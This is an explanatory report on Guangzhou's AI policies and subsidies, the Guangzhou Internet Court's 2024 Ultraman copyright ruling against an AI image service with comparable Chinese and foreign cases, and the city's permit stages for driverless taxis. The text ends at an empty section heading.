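# Guangzhou's AI policy, the Ultraman copyright ruling and the city's robotaxis

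## What AI policies and resources does Guangzhou have?

Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province in southern China, is a port and manufacturing city a short train ride from Hong Kong. Two Chinese ministries have each named it a pilot city for artificial intelligence. It has one of China's three internet courts, which hear disputes that arise online; the others are in Beijing and Hangzhou. In February 2024, the Guangzhou court ruled that a generative-AI service was liable for producing pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, one of the first rulings of its kind in the world. Two local companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, carry paying passengers around the city in robotaxis, which drive themselves within set areas and need no human to take over.

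### Who decides what

National bodies write the rules that bind every AI company in China. The main ones for chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures, which have applied to generative-AI services open to the public since 15 August 2023. Guangzhou's municipal people's congress and its standing committee pass local regulations. The municipal government (广州市人民政府) drafts the city's plans and pays the subsidies through its bureaus. The congress approved the current five-year plan, 广州市人民政府's *广州市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), on 21 January 2026. The plan names AI as one of five "strategic pioneering" industries, alongside semiconductors, energy storage, aerospace and biomanufacturing.

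The city has also been preparing its own AI law. *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (第一财经, 2026) gave October 2026 as the planned date for the third reading and vote. *广州拟为人工智能立法* (曹, 郭 and 穗, 2026) summarised the draft released for public comment in August, which mostly assigns tasks to officials. The city would have to set up a leading group for AI and a committee of outside experts that meets once a year. Every year it would also publish a catalogue of public data open to developers and a list of places where companies can try out AI products. The draft includes a few prohibitions, such as a ban on using AI in self-driving vehicles or medical assistance without an effective way to intervene.

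An undated city layout, 广州市人民政府's *广州市人工智能产业发展布局*, assigns AI industries to districts, four of which matter here. Huangpu, the factory district in the east, shares its administration with a national development zone and gets industrial robots, chips and sensors. Tianhe, the business centre, gets machine learning and language software. Haizhu, across the river, contains Pazhou, the riverside area where the city has concentrated its digital industry, and gets speech recognition and service robots. Nansha, at the southern tip and nearest to Hong Kong, gets basic research, computer vision and unmanned boats. The assignments overlap considerably (all four districts are to develop smart products of some kind), so the layout reads more like a list of what each district already wanted than a division of labour.

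Regulations give two districts unusual freedom to use city-level powers. Since 1 November 2024, the development zone in Huangpu has been allowed to use the city-level powers that Guangzhou has given to other national economic zones, according to ijiwei (2024). *《广州市南沙人才发展促进条例》11月1日起施行* (莫, 2026) describes a regulation on skilled workers in Nansha that took effect on 1 November 2026 and moves the city's powers over recruitment and professional titles down to the district. The city has a year from that date to publish the list of powers, so the extent of the transfer is not yet settled.

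Guangzhou's courts apply national law. The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the Ultraman case under copyright law and the Interim Measures, and city plans do not change those rules. Local lawmakers can set more of their own rules where national law has few, which is why the city has a 2025 regulation on intelligent connected vehicles, the Chinese legal term for vehicles with automated driving and data links.

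### Two national titles and a local zone

Guangzhou has two national AI titles, but English-language reports call both "pilot zone", and many readers take them for one. The science ministry's title is 国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区, an "innovation and development" zone, where 试验区 means "experimental zone". The industry ministry's title is 国家人工智能创新应用先导区, an "innovation and application" zone, where 先导区 means something closer to "leading zone".

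The science ministry approved Guangzhou as a pilot zone for AI innovation and development on 3 September 2020, according to *The timeline and key priorities for establishing China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a research appendix that lists 18 such zones. Eight days later, Xinhua Silk Road's *China to set up new AI innovative development pilot zone in Guangzhou* (2020) reported the ministry's letter to the provincial government. The industry ministry named Guangzhou a pilot zone for AI application on 19 February 2021, along with Beijing, Tianjin's Binhai New Area, Hangzhou and Chengdu, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *China supports establishment of five new national pilot zones for AI application* (2021). Global Trade Alert's *China* (2021), an entry in a database of trade measures, gives the same date for the ministry's circular, and China Daily's *AI Innovation Areas Slated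 for Construction* (2021) lists the same five places. The industry ministry wanted Guangzhou to concentrate on smart devices, software and equipment. The science ministry's letter was broader, covering research, applications, regulation and the use of AI in running the city.

What does the science ministry's title oblige a city to do? The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019) were the version in force when Guangzhou got its approval. They set four tasks:

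- demonstrate AI in fields such as manufacturing, medical care and transport;
- try out policies, for instance on data, intellectual property and finance;
- run long-term "social experiments" that record what AI does to jobs, incomes and behaviour;
- build computing and data infrastructure.

The city must send the ministry a report by the end of each December, and the ministry evaluates the zone "in due course". Under the guidelines, the ministry supports the zones "through policies and resources", and local governments must increase their own spending. The guidelines include no central grant of a stated size and no exemption from national law. A company in Guangzhou therefore benefits from the title only through whatever the city decides to offer under it.

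On 29 September 2020, less than four weeks after Guangzhou's approval, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020) replaced the earlier version. The revision put more weight on solving major problems in AI research and bringing results to market. It kept the goal of about 20 zones by 2023, and there were 18 by November 2021.

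It is hard to tell whether the title has had any effect. Economists usually test schemes of this kind with a difference-in-differences comparison. They measure how much an outcome, such as the number of AI patents, changed in the pilot cities after approval, then subtract the change over the same years in cities without the title. The result estimates the title's effect, provided the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The 18 approvals came between February 2019 and November 2021, so economists can also compare each city with those approved earlier or later.

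The parallel-trends assumption looks weak here. To apply, a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan, AI-adjacent industries worth more than 20 billion, strong universities and its own AI budget. Such cities were probably pulling ahead anyway. The two titles also overlap, since all eight places that held the industry ministry's title by February 2021 lie wholly or partly in cities that also have the science ministry's. Guangzhou received the two titles five and a half months apart, too close together for yearly statistics to separate their effects. Even a sound average over 18 cities would not show what happened in Guangzhou.

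The Guangzhou Artificial Intelligence and Digital Economy Pilot Zone at Pazhou is a separate zone with a confusingly similar name. It was created locally and has its core in Haizhu. The city approved an industrial guideline for it in May 2021, and the province gave its approval in October 2022. Qiu (2023), in *New economic zone launched in Guangzhou*, reported that the zone opened in February 2023 and cited local government figures of more than 34,000 companies with over 400 billion yuan in revenue. These figures cover all companies in the zone, whatever their industry. Part of the zone is at Yuzhu, in Huangpu. In *Yuzhu taking on big role in Guangzhou AI, digital economy industries* (2021), Guangzhou Development District promised that Yuzhu would have more than 200 key enterprises and 50 billion yuan in core revenue by the end of 2022.

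### How much money is on offer

The most detailed list of city subsidies is a consultation draft from the municipal science bureau, 广州市科技局's *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*. Its starting date still has an X for the month and the day, so it is evidence of what the bureau proposed and not of what the city has paid. Tianhe's measures are firmer. Tianhe District's *Tianhe works hard to advance AI industry* (2024) gives 7 December 2024 as the day they were due to take effect. Side by side, the main offers look like this (all sums in yuan; seven yuan make about one US dollar):

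| Purpose | City draft, 2024–2026 | Tianhe district |
|---|---|---|
| Using computing power | Vouchers for rented computing: up to 3 million per company and 100 million in total each year | Half the price of purchased equipment, up to 1.5 million a year |
| Running or building computing centres | Up to 10 million for a new centre above 500 petaflops | Up to 1 million a year for recognised public centres |
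| Large models | Up to 150 × 10,000 (1.5 million) for a registered model with at least five market uses and contracts above 10 million | 10% of the previous year's research spending, up to 1 million, for companies that have registered a model |
| Open-source platforms | 30% of the investment, up to 10 million | Up to 2 million, once |

A "registered" company has completed the national filing for generative-AI services, so both governments are paying for compliance with Beijing's rules as well as for technology. The subsidy ceilings are low. A company reaches Tianhe's limit for equipment with a purchase of 3 million yuan, and its limit for model developers with a research budget of 10 million. The city's voucher fund would cover 33 companies at the full rate. This money is a real help to a start-up adapting an existing model to hospital records, but almost irrelevant to anyone training a large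 general model from scratch.

Under the same draft, the city and Haizhu would split the larger cost of a demonstration zone for large models, up to 310 million yuan a year in total. 大洋网's *AI产业三项“唯一”秀出广州实力* (2026) mentions an industrial investment fund of 20 billion yuan, though such funds buy stakes in companies and expect to get their money back.

Huangpu has done the most to develop computing. In June 2025 the district introduced vouchers for computing power, models, data and trial uses, according to 新浪广东's strongly promotional article *全面拥抱AI，冲刺千亿产值 从“工业重镇”到“AI之城”，黄埔实现五年跨越* (2026). The article puts the district's AI computing capacity at more than 15,000 petaflops in mid-2026 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Huangpu wants to add over 50,000 more by 2030, partly by sending work that can tolerate delay to data centres in western China, where energy is cheaper.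 Four more projects worth almost 4.9 billion yuan broke ground in Huangpu in April 2026. Still, the city was starting from a modest base, as 大洋网 reports that the computing projects begun this year should give Guangzhou its first single centre with 10,000 AI chips.

### Which targets can anyone check?

Guangzhou's AI plans set round-number targets that seem unlikely to have come from forecasting. The plan for 2021 to 2023, 广州市人民政府's *广州市人工智能产业链高质量发展三年行动计划（2021—2023年）*, called for 10 AI parks, 100 demonstration uses and about 1,000 AI companies. The 2024 draft called for 10 parks, 100 uses and 1,000 "key" companies. In March 2026 the city issued a plan for 2030. According to gmt8press' *By 2030, the penetration rate of new generation smart terminals and smart* (2026), it calls for 10 shared technology platforms, 100 competitive models for particular industries, 1,000 uses and tens of thousands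 of companies.

The summary also refers to a "trillion-dollar" AI ecosystem by 2030. This must be a mistake for a trillion yuan, since Guangzhou's entire economy was about 3.2 trillion yuan (some 450 billion dollars) in 2025.

In July 2026, Guangzhou had more than 2,200 "AI-related" companies, according to 大洋网. That would be well above the city's old target of 1,000, but the figure comes two and a half years after the deadline, and "AI-related" can be defined broadly. Qiu (2023), in *Guangdong to establish national hub for the AI industry by 2025*, reported a target of 2,000 AI companies for the whole province, which also contains Shenzhen, and Guangzhou alone now reports more than that. The high count partly reflects growth, but surely also generous counting.

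The target of 100 industry models has a similar problem. The city had 96 registered large models by July 2026, so by a simple count it will reach the target years early. But registration shows only that a company has completed the national filing, while the 2030 target is for models that can compete in the market. "Uses" are an even looser measure, since the city's health sector offered 514 of them to AI companies at a single event on 22 July 2026. The goal of a "penetration rate" above 90% for new smart devices and AI agents repeats a national target from August 2025, and the summary does not state what total the percentage is based on.

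Guangzhou had not met one clear target by August 2026. The 2024 draft promised a single platform to share out computing power across the city by 2026, but the AI regulation released for comment that August still lists the platform as something to plan and build. ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026) reports that the province met its own headline goal of a core AI industry worth more than 300 billion yuan in 2025, though that total doesn't show how much of the industry is in Guangzhou.

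Tianhe district set a target of having, by the end of 2026, at least ten large-model companies that are either unicorns (private companies worth a billion dollars or more) or national "little giants", an official label for strong specialist firms. It had one unicorn and seven little giants at the end of 2023, so the target was not ambitious if those count toward it.

The best yardstick for 2030 is probably the core digital industries' share of the city's output, which the five-year plan aims to raise from 15.0% in 2025 to 18.0%. Statisticians publish this sort of figure regularly. However, it covers much more than AI, and the plan marks the target as "expected", using "binding" mainly for targets on pollution, forests and safety.

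### The research base

Guangzhou's most famous machine is Tianhe-2, a supercomputer built by China's National University of Defense Technology and housed at the National Supercomputer Center on Sun Yat-sen University's campus. It led the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, from June 2013 until June 2016, with a measured speed of 33.9 petaflops. It used Intel processors, and a planned Intel upgrade fell through after the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the centre in February 2015, citing suspected work related to nuclear weapons. The defence university designed its own accelerator chips instead, which raised the machine's speed to about 61 petaflops by 2018. A successor made with Chinese technology, Tianhe Xingyi, followed in December 2023, and the science bureau's 2024 draft still listed completing the centre's new domestic system as a task.

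The TOP500 figures can't be compared directly with Huangpu's 15,000 petaflops, because the TOP500 measures calculations with 64-bit numbers, which physical simulations need. AI centres generally quote speeds for much shorter numbers, which are precise enough for training a neural network and which chips process far faster. Tianhe-2 was built for simulation, and today it is more useful to AI for scientific computing and for the engineers around it than for training large models. The city has a separate public computing centre for commercial AI work, and it backs an innovation centre for Kunpeng and Ascend, Huawei's lines of processors.

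Pazhou Lab is the provincial laboratory for AI and the digital economy. The 2021 plan made it one of two main bases for original research and new companies, and assigned it a supporting role, under the science bureau, in work on deep learning theory. The same plan chose four local universities to train AI specialists, with Sun Yat-sen University at the head, followed by South China University of Technology, Guangdong University of Technology and Guangzhou University. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology opened its Guangzhou campus in Nansha in 2022 and teaches AI to research students there. The 2024 draft lists the campus alongside Pazhou Lab as a cluster to build up. These documents don't include counts of papers, models or companies produced by the lab or the campus. The five-year plan cites Guangzhou's rise from 15th to 6th among the world's research cities in the Nature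 Index, a ranking based on articles in leading science journals, but the index covers the natural and health sciences in general.

In an undated work plan from the early 2020s, 广州市科学技术局, the science bureau, acknowledged that most of the city's AI companies build applications and few work on underlying technology such as chips and basic software. It added that organisations had little incentive to open their operations to AI trials. The city has since worked hard on the trials, and the 514 offers from the health sector are one result. It has had less success in turning research into products, and the 2026 five-year plan still lists blockages in that process among Guangzhou's main problems.

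## Why was an AI image service held liable for pictures of Ultraman?

Ultraman is a silver and red giant who has been fighting monsters on Japanese television since 1966. Tsuburaya Productions owns the copyright and gave Shanghai Character License Administrative (SCLA) an exclusive licence for China, with the right to sue infringers.

In late December 2023, SCLA found that a website generated pictures of Ultraman on request. The judgment calls the site "Tab" and does not name the company behind it. The site offered a chatbot and an image generator, which sent each prompt through a programming interface to another firm's model and showed the user the resulting picture. SCLA sued in the Guangzhou Internet Court, which ruled on 8 February 2024. Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024) puts the time from filing to judgment at one month and three days.

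SCLA relied on the rights of reproduction, adaptation, and dissemination over information networks (putting a work online where the public can reach it at any time). It asked the court to make the company stop generating Ultraman, delete the Ultraman material from its training data and pay 300,000 yuan. *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* (呉, 2025), a Japanese study of the case, reports the company's defence that it had already stopped by the time the complaint arrived, that the model belonged to someone else, that it had never received any membership fees, and that SCLA had no proof of a loss.

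### Copying and adapting

To find infringement, a Chinese court must establish that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the new work is substantially similar to it. Ultraman is famous in China and streams on major sites such as iQiyi, so the court presumed that the defendant could have seen it, and the defendant offered no evidence to the contrary.

To assess similarity, the court compared ten of Tab's pictures with the design of Ultraman Tiga, one of the heroes in the series. The simplest prompt, a request to generate Ultraman, produced a silver figure with red stripes, a line running from a crystal on the forehead down to the mouth, egg-shaped eyes on either side of the line, and a striped, V-shaped guard across the chest. These features all came from Tsuburaya's design, and the picture added nothing of note. The court found that three pictures of this kind infringed the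 reproduction right.

If a user asks for Ultraman in an illustrated style, the drawing looks different overall but keeps the chest guard, the crystal on the chest and the red lines running down from the armpits. The court called this adaptation, meaning a new version that keeps part of the original expression and adds features of its own. It classed seven pictures as adaptations, including four that mixed Ultraman's features with other cartoon characters. Only the copyright owner or a licensee may authorise an adaptation, so the company was liable despite the change of style.

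The court did not rule separately on online dissemination, because it had already found that the same acts infringed the other two rights. Foerg's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* (2024) and LexBlog report that the court found this right infringed too. That seems to be a mistake, since Bird & Bird, 呉 and KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* all say the court left the point undecided.

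The reasoning on access is the weakest part of the judgment. As 呉 notes, it is unclear whose access matters. The company had not trained any model, so whether its staff could watch Ultraman on iQiyi has little bearing on where the pictures came from. More likely, the model's developer had pictures of Ultraman in its training data. 呉 also worries that if being available online is enough to prove access, later cases will be decided on similarity alone, and someone who gets a lookalike by chance will be an infringer. A chance resemblance was hardly possible here, because the user had typed the character's name.

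### What the company should have done

The company owed damages only if it was at fault, so the court considered whether it had met its duty of care, meaning the precautions the court expects of a service provider. The court took those precautions from the Interim Measures.

The company replied that the Measures did not apply to it, because it only passed prompts to someone else's model. But Article 22 defines a provider to include anyone who offers generative AI through a programming interface, so the argument failed. The court then found three shortcomings, which KWM match to articles of the Measures:

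- On the day of the trial, the site still had no channel through which copyright holders could complain (Article 15).
- Neither the terms of use nor anything else on the site warned users not to infringe other people's rights (Article 4). The court thought that ordinary users might not understand the risk.
- The pictures had no label marking them as AI-generated (Article 12). In the court's view, labels protect copyright holders as well as the public.

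These failings are only loosely connected to the harm. A complaint channel might have let SCLA stop the pictures sooner, but a label would not have changed their resemblance to Ultraman. Jiang and Wu (2024) argue in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence* that the court's focus on the duty of care had a practical advantage, because it shifted the burden of proof on causation to the defendant and avoided problems of evidence that have troubled European and American courts.

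The duty of care affected the damages, but the order to stop followed from the infringement itself. A company that had done all three things would presumably still have received that order if its model kept producing images of Ultraman, but it would not have had to pay damages.

### The remedies

After it was sued, the company blocked prompts containing the word "Ultraman". According to Foerg, users could get around this by typing related terms such as "Tiga". The court gave the company some credit for the filter but ordered it to do more so that ordinary prompts related to Ultraman would no longer produce substantially similar pictures.

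The court awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 dollars), including the cost of collecting evidence. That was a thirtieth of what SCLA had claimed. Neither side's evidence showed SCLA's losses or the company's earnings, and in such cases Chinese copyright law lets a court set damages between 500 and 5 million yuan. The court weighed Ultraman's fame against the company's attempt at filtering and the limited reach of the service. SCLA also had to pay 1,400 of the 2,900 yuan in court fees, so it gained little money from the case.

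The court refused to order the company to delete material from the training data because the company used someone else's model and had not trained it. As Bird & Bird point out, SCLA had not sued the model's developer, and the court did not address the developer's liability. The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether training on Ultraman was lawful, or what a court would order against a company that trains its own model. INTA's *Guangzhou Court Makes Landmark Decision on AIGC Copyright Infringement* lists removing material from the training database among the duties of AI providers, but the judgment imposed no such duty on this company.

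### Does the ruling hold up?

For each picture, the user typed the prompt, the developer's model turned it into an image, and Tab connected the two. The court treated Tab as the party that did the copying. LexBlog doubts this because the developer probably introduced Ultraman to the model. It suggests that Tab's role looks more like dissemination, a separate right that the court did not decide whether Tab had infringed. LexBlog also says the court should have discussed how to divide responsibility between Tab and the developer.

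The case against blaming the user is stronger. A prompt that just names Ultraman contributes nothing to the chest guard or the eyes, and everything copyright protects in the picture came from the system. 呉 favours holding Tab responsible rather than the developer, because Tab controlled what users could generate (its filter partly worked) and stood to profit from memberships. He compares this with a Japanese doctrine from a 1988 Supreme Court case, which held the owners of a karaoke bar liable on similar grounds for their customers' singing. Holding the service responsible is also more practical, because the copyright holder can find the website but may never learn whose model it uses. If Tab thinks the developer should pay, it can negotiate that in its contract.

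SCLA produced the evidence with its own prompts, but it typed the character's name, as an ordinary fan would. AI companies in American lawsuits have complained that plaintiffs "hack" their systems with carefully crafted prompts, but that complaint would have been hard to make here.

Keyword filters are a poor way to comply with the order because they only check a prompt for listed words, while the model responds to anything it associates with the character. Blocking "Tiga" still lets through the names of dozens of other heroes, misspellings, other languages, and plain descriptions of a silver giant with a V-shaped chest guard. A longer list also starts to block harmless requests. The company could instead compare each finished picture with reference images of Ultraman before showing it. This would also catch pictures prompted by descriptions, but it would add some cost per picture and cause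 some false alarms. Retraining the model would probably work best, but only the developer can do that. In *Ultrainfringing*, Ghosh (2024) asks how much filtering a court can demand and what triggers the duty to filter, questions that American courts have also faced over YouTube. On the first question, the Guangzhou court set a required result and left the method to the company. The standard is based on ordinary prompts, so the company should not be in breach if a determined user finds an obscure workaround.

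Even a small firm could afford the complaint form, the warning and the label, which a competent developer could add to a website within days. The court wrote that it is "unwise to overburden service providers with duties" while the industry is young, and asked for "reasonable, affordable precautions". Filtering costs more, particularly if the owner of every famous character asks for it. However, the order covered only Ultraman, and Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, conclude from the Chinese cases so far that AI platforms have no general obligation to screen prompts in advance. Chinese courts also don't treat every bad output as the provider's fault. 宋 and 王 (2026), in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, describe a case in which a provider was not liable after its chatbot gave a man false information about a university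 campus.

### First in the world?

Global Times' *China issues world's 1st legally binding verdict on copyright infringement* (2024) presented the case as a global first. The note published with the English translation of the judgment, Guangzhou Internet Court (2024), describes it only as "possibly" the first case in which a court found the company running such a service directly liable, rather than liable for helping its users infringe. This narrower claim is probably right. Artists and authors had been suing AI companies in the United States since January 2023, but according to 呉 none of those cases had reached judgment by July 2024. The case was not the first ruling on AI and copyright, since Chinese courts had already decided who owns AI-generated pictures.

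The judgment has little authority over other courts, even though it was the first of its kind. A Chinese judgment binds only its parties. Other courts must take account of the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court selects, but they need to follow an ordinary first-instance ruling only if they find its reasoning persuasive. INTA reports that the judgment has taken legal effect, which means no higher court reviewed it. The company had little reason to appeal, since only 10,000 yuan was at stake.

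### Hangzhou and Shanghai

On 20 February 2024, twelve days after its win in Guangzhou, SCLA sued again, this time in Hangzhou. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* gives the filing date and names the defendant (Shanghai Xinchuanghua is SCLA's Chinese name).

Unlike Tab, the Hangzhou platform let users upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on that steers a large image model towards a particular character or style. Some users had trained and shared Ultraman LoRAs, so anyone on the platform could generate Ultraman reliably.

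The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 that the platform was liable for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else to infringe when it knew or should have known about it. The court did not find the platform directly liable, because the evidence did not show that the platform itself had supplied the infringing content. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court reasoned that the platform should have noticed the infringement because Ultraman is so famous and the platform had promoted the LoRAs on its home page under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". The court also found the infringement foreseeable because a LoRA reproduces a character consistently. It noted that the platform made money from memberships, stated in its user agreement that it would not review uploads, and started blocking content only after SCLA had sued. The court ordered the platform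 to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs and to pay 30,000 yuan.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling on 30 December 2024. Its decision adds only limited support for contributory liability, because SCLA brought the appeal and most of the judgment concerned its separate claim of unfair competition, which failed.

The Shanghai case involved Medusa, a character from the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user had trained a Medusa LoRA on a set of pictures and published it on an AI platform. On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court held the user directly liable and cleared the platform. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) puts the damages at 50,000 yuan. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property 2026* that the platform had a complaint mechanism and intellectual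 property clauses in its user agreement, and that there was no evidence of fault. In May 2026, MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* reported that a Shanghai court had upheld both parts of the ruling in what must be the same case.

| | Guangzhou, February 2024 | Hangzhou, September 2024 | Shanghai, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users supplied | A short prompt | Pictures to train a LoRA, then prompts | Pictures to train a LoRA, then prompts |
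| Who was liable | The service, directly | The platform, for contributing | The user, directly |
| Damages | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |

Ma and colleagues see a consensus in the three cases that AI platforms are not directly liable when users upload the data and write the prompts. The Hangzhou and Shanghai rulings fit that view. The Guangzhou ruling is compatible with it only because Tab's users uploaded nothing, so the character must have come from the system. The Guangzhou ruling is still the closest precedent of the three for an ordinary image generator that draws a famous character from its name alone, and neither of the later courts had to decide whether it was right.

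The simple precautions also mattered more in the later cases. In Guangzhou they could have reduced or removed the damages. In Shanghai they helped clear the platform of all liability, and in Hangzhou the platform's lack of them counted against it.

Ma and colleagues report that the Hangzhou court accepted AI training as fair use and therefore refused to order deletion of the training data. Hogan Lovells is more tentative, saying that AI-made images could in theory qualify as fair use if there is no evidence that the technology uses a work's original elements and harms its normal use or the owner's interests. A developer would be unwise to rely on the broader reading from Ma and colleagues.

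### Labels and foreign rulings

China has since made detailed rules for labelling, the third item in the Guangzhou court's duty of care. National measures in force since 1 September 2025 require AI services to put a visible label on generated pictures that might mislead the public, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A provider may leave off the visible label at a user's request if it has explained the user's responsibilities and keeps a record. Copyright holders can now check for missing labels using a written standard, but a label still doesn't make an infringing picture lawful.

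Much of the recent litigation abroad has been about training. *美國近期司法實務對於生成式AI合理使用適用之研析* (林, 2026) compares two rulings from federal courts in California, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, on whether using books to train language models is fair use. Neither ruling decided who is liable when a model's output copies a protected work. In London, Getty Images dropped its claim about Stability AI's outputs during the trial, and in November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the image model was itself an infringing copy. The appeal focuses on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, according to ITBear's *Getty诉Stability AI版权案二审焦点在模型权重* (2026).

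A German ruling from the same month is much closer to Guangzhou's. A Munich court held OpenAI, rather than the user, liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple prompts. It went further than the Guangzhou court by ruling that the lyrics stored in the model were themselves unlawful copies. The Munich court had to address that question because OpenAI had trained the model itself, while the Guangzhou court could avoid it because Tab used someone else's model.

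## What must a company do to run driverless taxis in Guangzhou?

To run driverless taxis in Guangzhou, a company must obtain a series of permits, each of which lets it do more with less human help in the car. The city has more say over self-driving cars than over copyright because no national statute yet specifies when a taxi may carry the public with nobody at the wheel. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* that conditions were not yet right for a national law and that cities could legislate first, building on the existing regulatory framework.

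### Levels, operators and permits

China's national standard sorts driving automation into six levels. Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes them as broadly parallel to the international SAE levels. Up to Level 2, a human drives and the system helps. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but can prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, so that person must stay ready. A Level 4 car must handle problems itself within its permitted area and conditions, stopping somewhere safe if necessary. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere. The trade site Laoyaoba lists the official names for Levels 3, 4 and 5 as "conditional", "high" and "full" automation.

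Level 4 describes what the car can do, so a Level 4 car may still have a safety operator who can intervene. The operator sits in the driver's seat at first and in a remote control room at later stages.

The national test rules, which three ministries issued in 2021, cover road testing and "demonstration application" (示范应用), in which a car carries people or goods on a trial basis. Cities have added "demonstration operation" (示范运营), in which the car carries them as a business. 厦门市工信局's *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, a draft from the city of Xiamen, defines the two kinds of demonstration in almost identical words, except that the second is "commercial". Guangzhou also uses demonstration operation as the stage between testing and ordinary commercial service.

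### From the first test to the first fare

A company that wants to run a taxi service with Level 4 cars in Guangzhou must first get a road-test permit. Under the 2021 national rules, it needs at least 5 million yuan of accident insurance for each car, or a guarantee for the same amount. Each car must first pass tests at a closed site, and it must keep data from at least the 90 seconds before any crash or failure. The safety operator needs at least three years' driving experience and training from the company. If a crash kills or seriously injures someone, the company must report it within 24 hours, and it can lose the permit if its car was mainly at fault.

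Kapok could choose from many roads. 夏 (2026), in *场景供给再扩容，覆盖全赛道！*, reports that by July 2026 Guangzhou had opened 1,375 ordinary roads for testing, with a one-way length of about 2,660 kilometres, and ten expressways, with another 263 kilometres. The ordinary roads are in eight of the city's eleven districts and the airport economic zone.

The remote-supervision test comes next. The driver's seat is empty, and a safety operator monitors the car over a data link. The operator usually helps the car make decisions, such as whether to pull round a parked lorry, but does not steer it. The car therefore has to brake and avoid obstacles without help, and respond safely if the link fails.

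Before the passenger test, which corresponds to the national rules' demonstration application, the car must have driven itself for 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres on the roads where it will carry people, with no traffic violations or at-fault crashes. This requirement is easy to meet. According to 夏, 20 companies had driven 26.33 million kilometres in 1.42 million hours of testing in Guangzhou, an average of 18.5 kilometres an hour. At that speed, Kapok's car would cover 1,000 kilometres in 54 hours, or about a week of long shifts.

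The commercial pilot is harder to enter. Guangzhou's industry, police and transport bureaus review applications jointly, according to 新华网's *广州发布第三批示范应用场景目录！* (2026), an article on the city's latest catalogue of approved uses. The catalogue, which the industry bureau issued on 30 June 2026, sets requirements for perception, response delay and the share of driving that the system does itself. It also sets a minimum for the average distance between disengagements (平均脱离间隔里程). A disengagement happens when a human takes over or the system switches itself off:

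average distance = kilometres driven in automated mode ÷ number of disengagements

Guangzhou has required a minimum distance for every demonstration use since 2023 and says it was the first Chinese city to do so. The best result on its grade-three ordinary roads in 2025 was 96,484 kilometres. 新华网 describes this as a 65-fold increase in a year, which puts the best result in 2024 below 1,500 kilometres. The cars have no doubt improved, but a company can also raise its score by telling its operators to intervene less readily, so a jump this large makes comparisons between years risky. The 2025 figure is also the best result, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary car in the fleet performs.

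According to China Daily (2023), a national guideline also requires operators to hold a licence, mark their cars clearly as self-driving, and use videos and signs to explain safety features and emergency exits to passengers. The transport ministry's 2023 guideline requires a safety operator on board every taxi with "high" automation (Level 4). It allows remote operators only for "full" automation, with the city's consent and at least one operator for every three cars. Read literally, the guideline does not allow Level 4 taxis to run without an operator on board, so those that do depend on local pilot permits.

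A separate national programme is stricter still. In November 2023, four ministries invited carmakers to seek approval for Level 3 and Level 4 models ready for mass production. 段, 王, 胡 and colleagues (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, explain that the carmaker and the fleet's operator must apply together and that the safety operator must sit in the driver's seat. Kapok could use this programme to get a production car approved, but not to run it without someone in the driver's seat.

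### How Guangzhou built its rules

Self-driving cars were on Guangzhou's open roads in 2017, before the city had a permit system for them. City departments issued guidance on road tests in 2018. The first catalogue of demonstration uses came out in August 2021 and had nine entries. The city announced a commercial pilot in 2022. A second catalogue in 2023 had ten entries and introduced the minimum distance between disengagements.

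These were all government policies, which officials can change fairly easily. A regulation from the municipal congress's standing committee is harder to reverse and gives companies a firmer basis for investment. The committee published a draft on 25 July 2024 and took comments until 15 August, according to MarkLines' *Guangzhou solicits public comments on regulations on ICV innovation, development*. Zheng (2024) reported in *Guangzhou drafts rules for self-driving* that the draft would support self-driving vehicles at airports and ports, on highways, and in bus and taxi services.

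Companies had input into the city's policy. In the same month, the housing bureau (广州市住房和城乡建设局) led work on a white paper about connected vehicles and smart roads, *2024广州智慧城市基础设施与智能网联汽车协同发展白皮书* (2024). Its contributors included Pony.ai, WeRide and local subsidiaries of Baidu and the ride-hailing company Didi. These companies know the technology better than most officials do, but they also have a stake in the policy because they need the permits.

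The finished regulation, 广州市智能网联汽车创新发展条例, took effect on 28 February 2025. Shenzhen already had one, although state media had forecast that Guangzhou would be the first city in Guangdong to legislate for self-driving. Shenzhen's standing committee adopted its regulation on 23 June 2022, according to the official English text, 深圳市司法局's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2024), and it took effect that August. By the time Guangzhou's regulation came into force, more than 50 cities had followed Shenzhen, according to An's *Over 50 Chinese Cities Issue Self-Driving, Intelligent Connected Vehicle Rules*.

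### What the 2025 regulation changes

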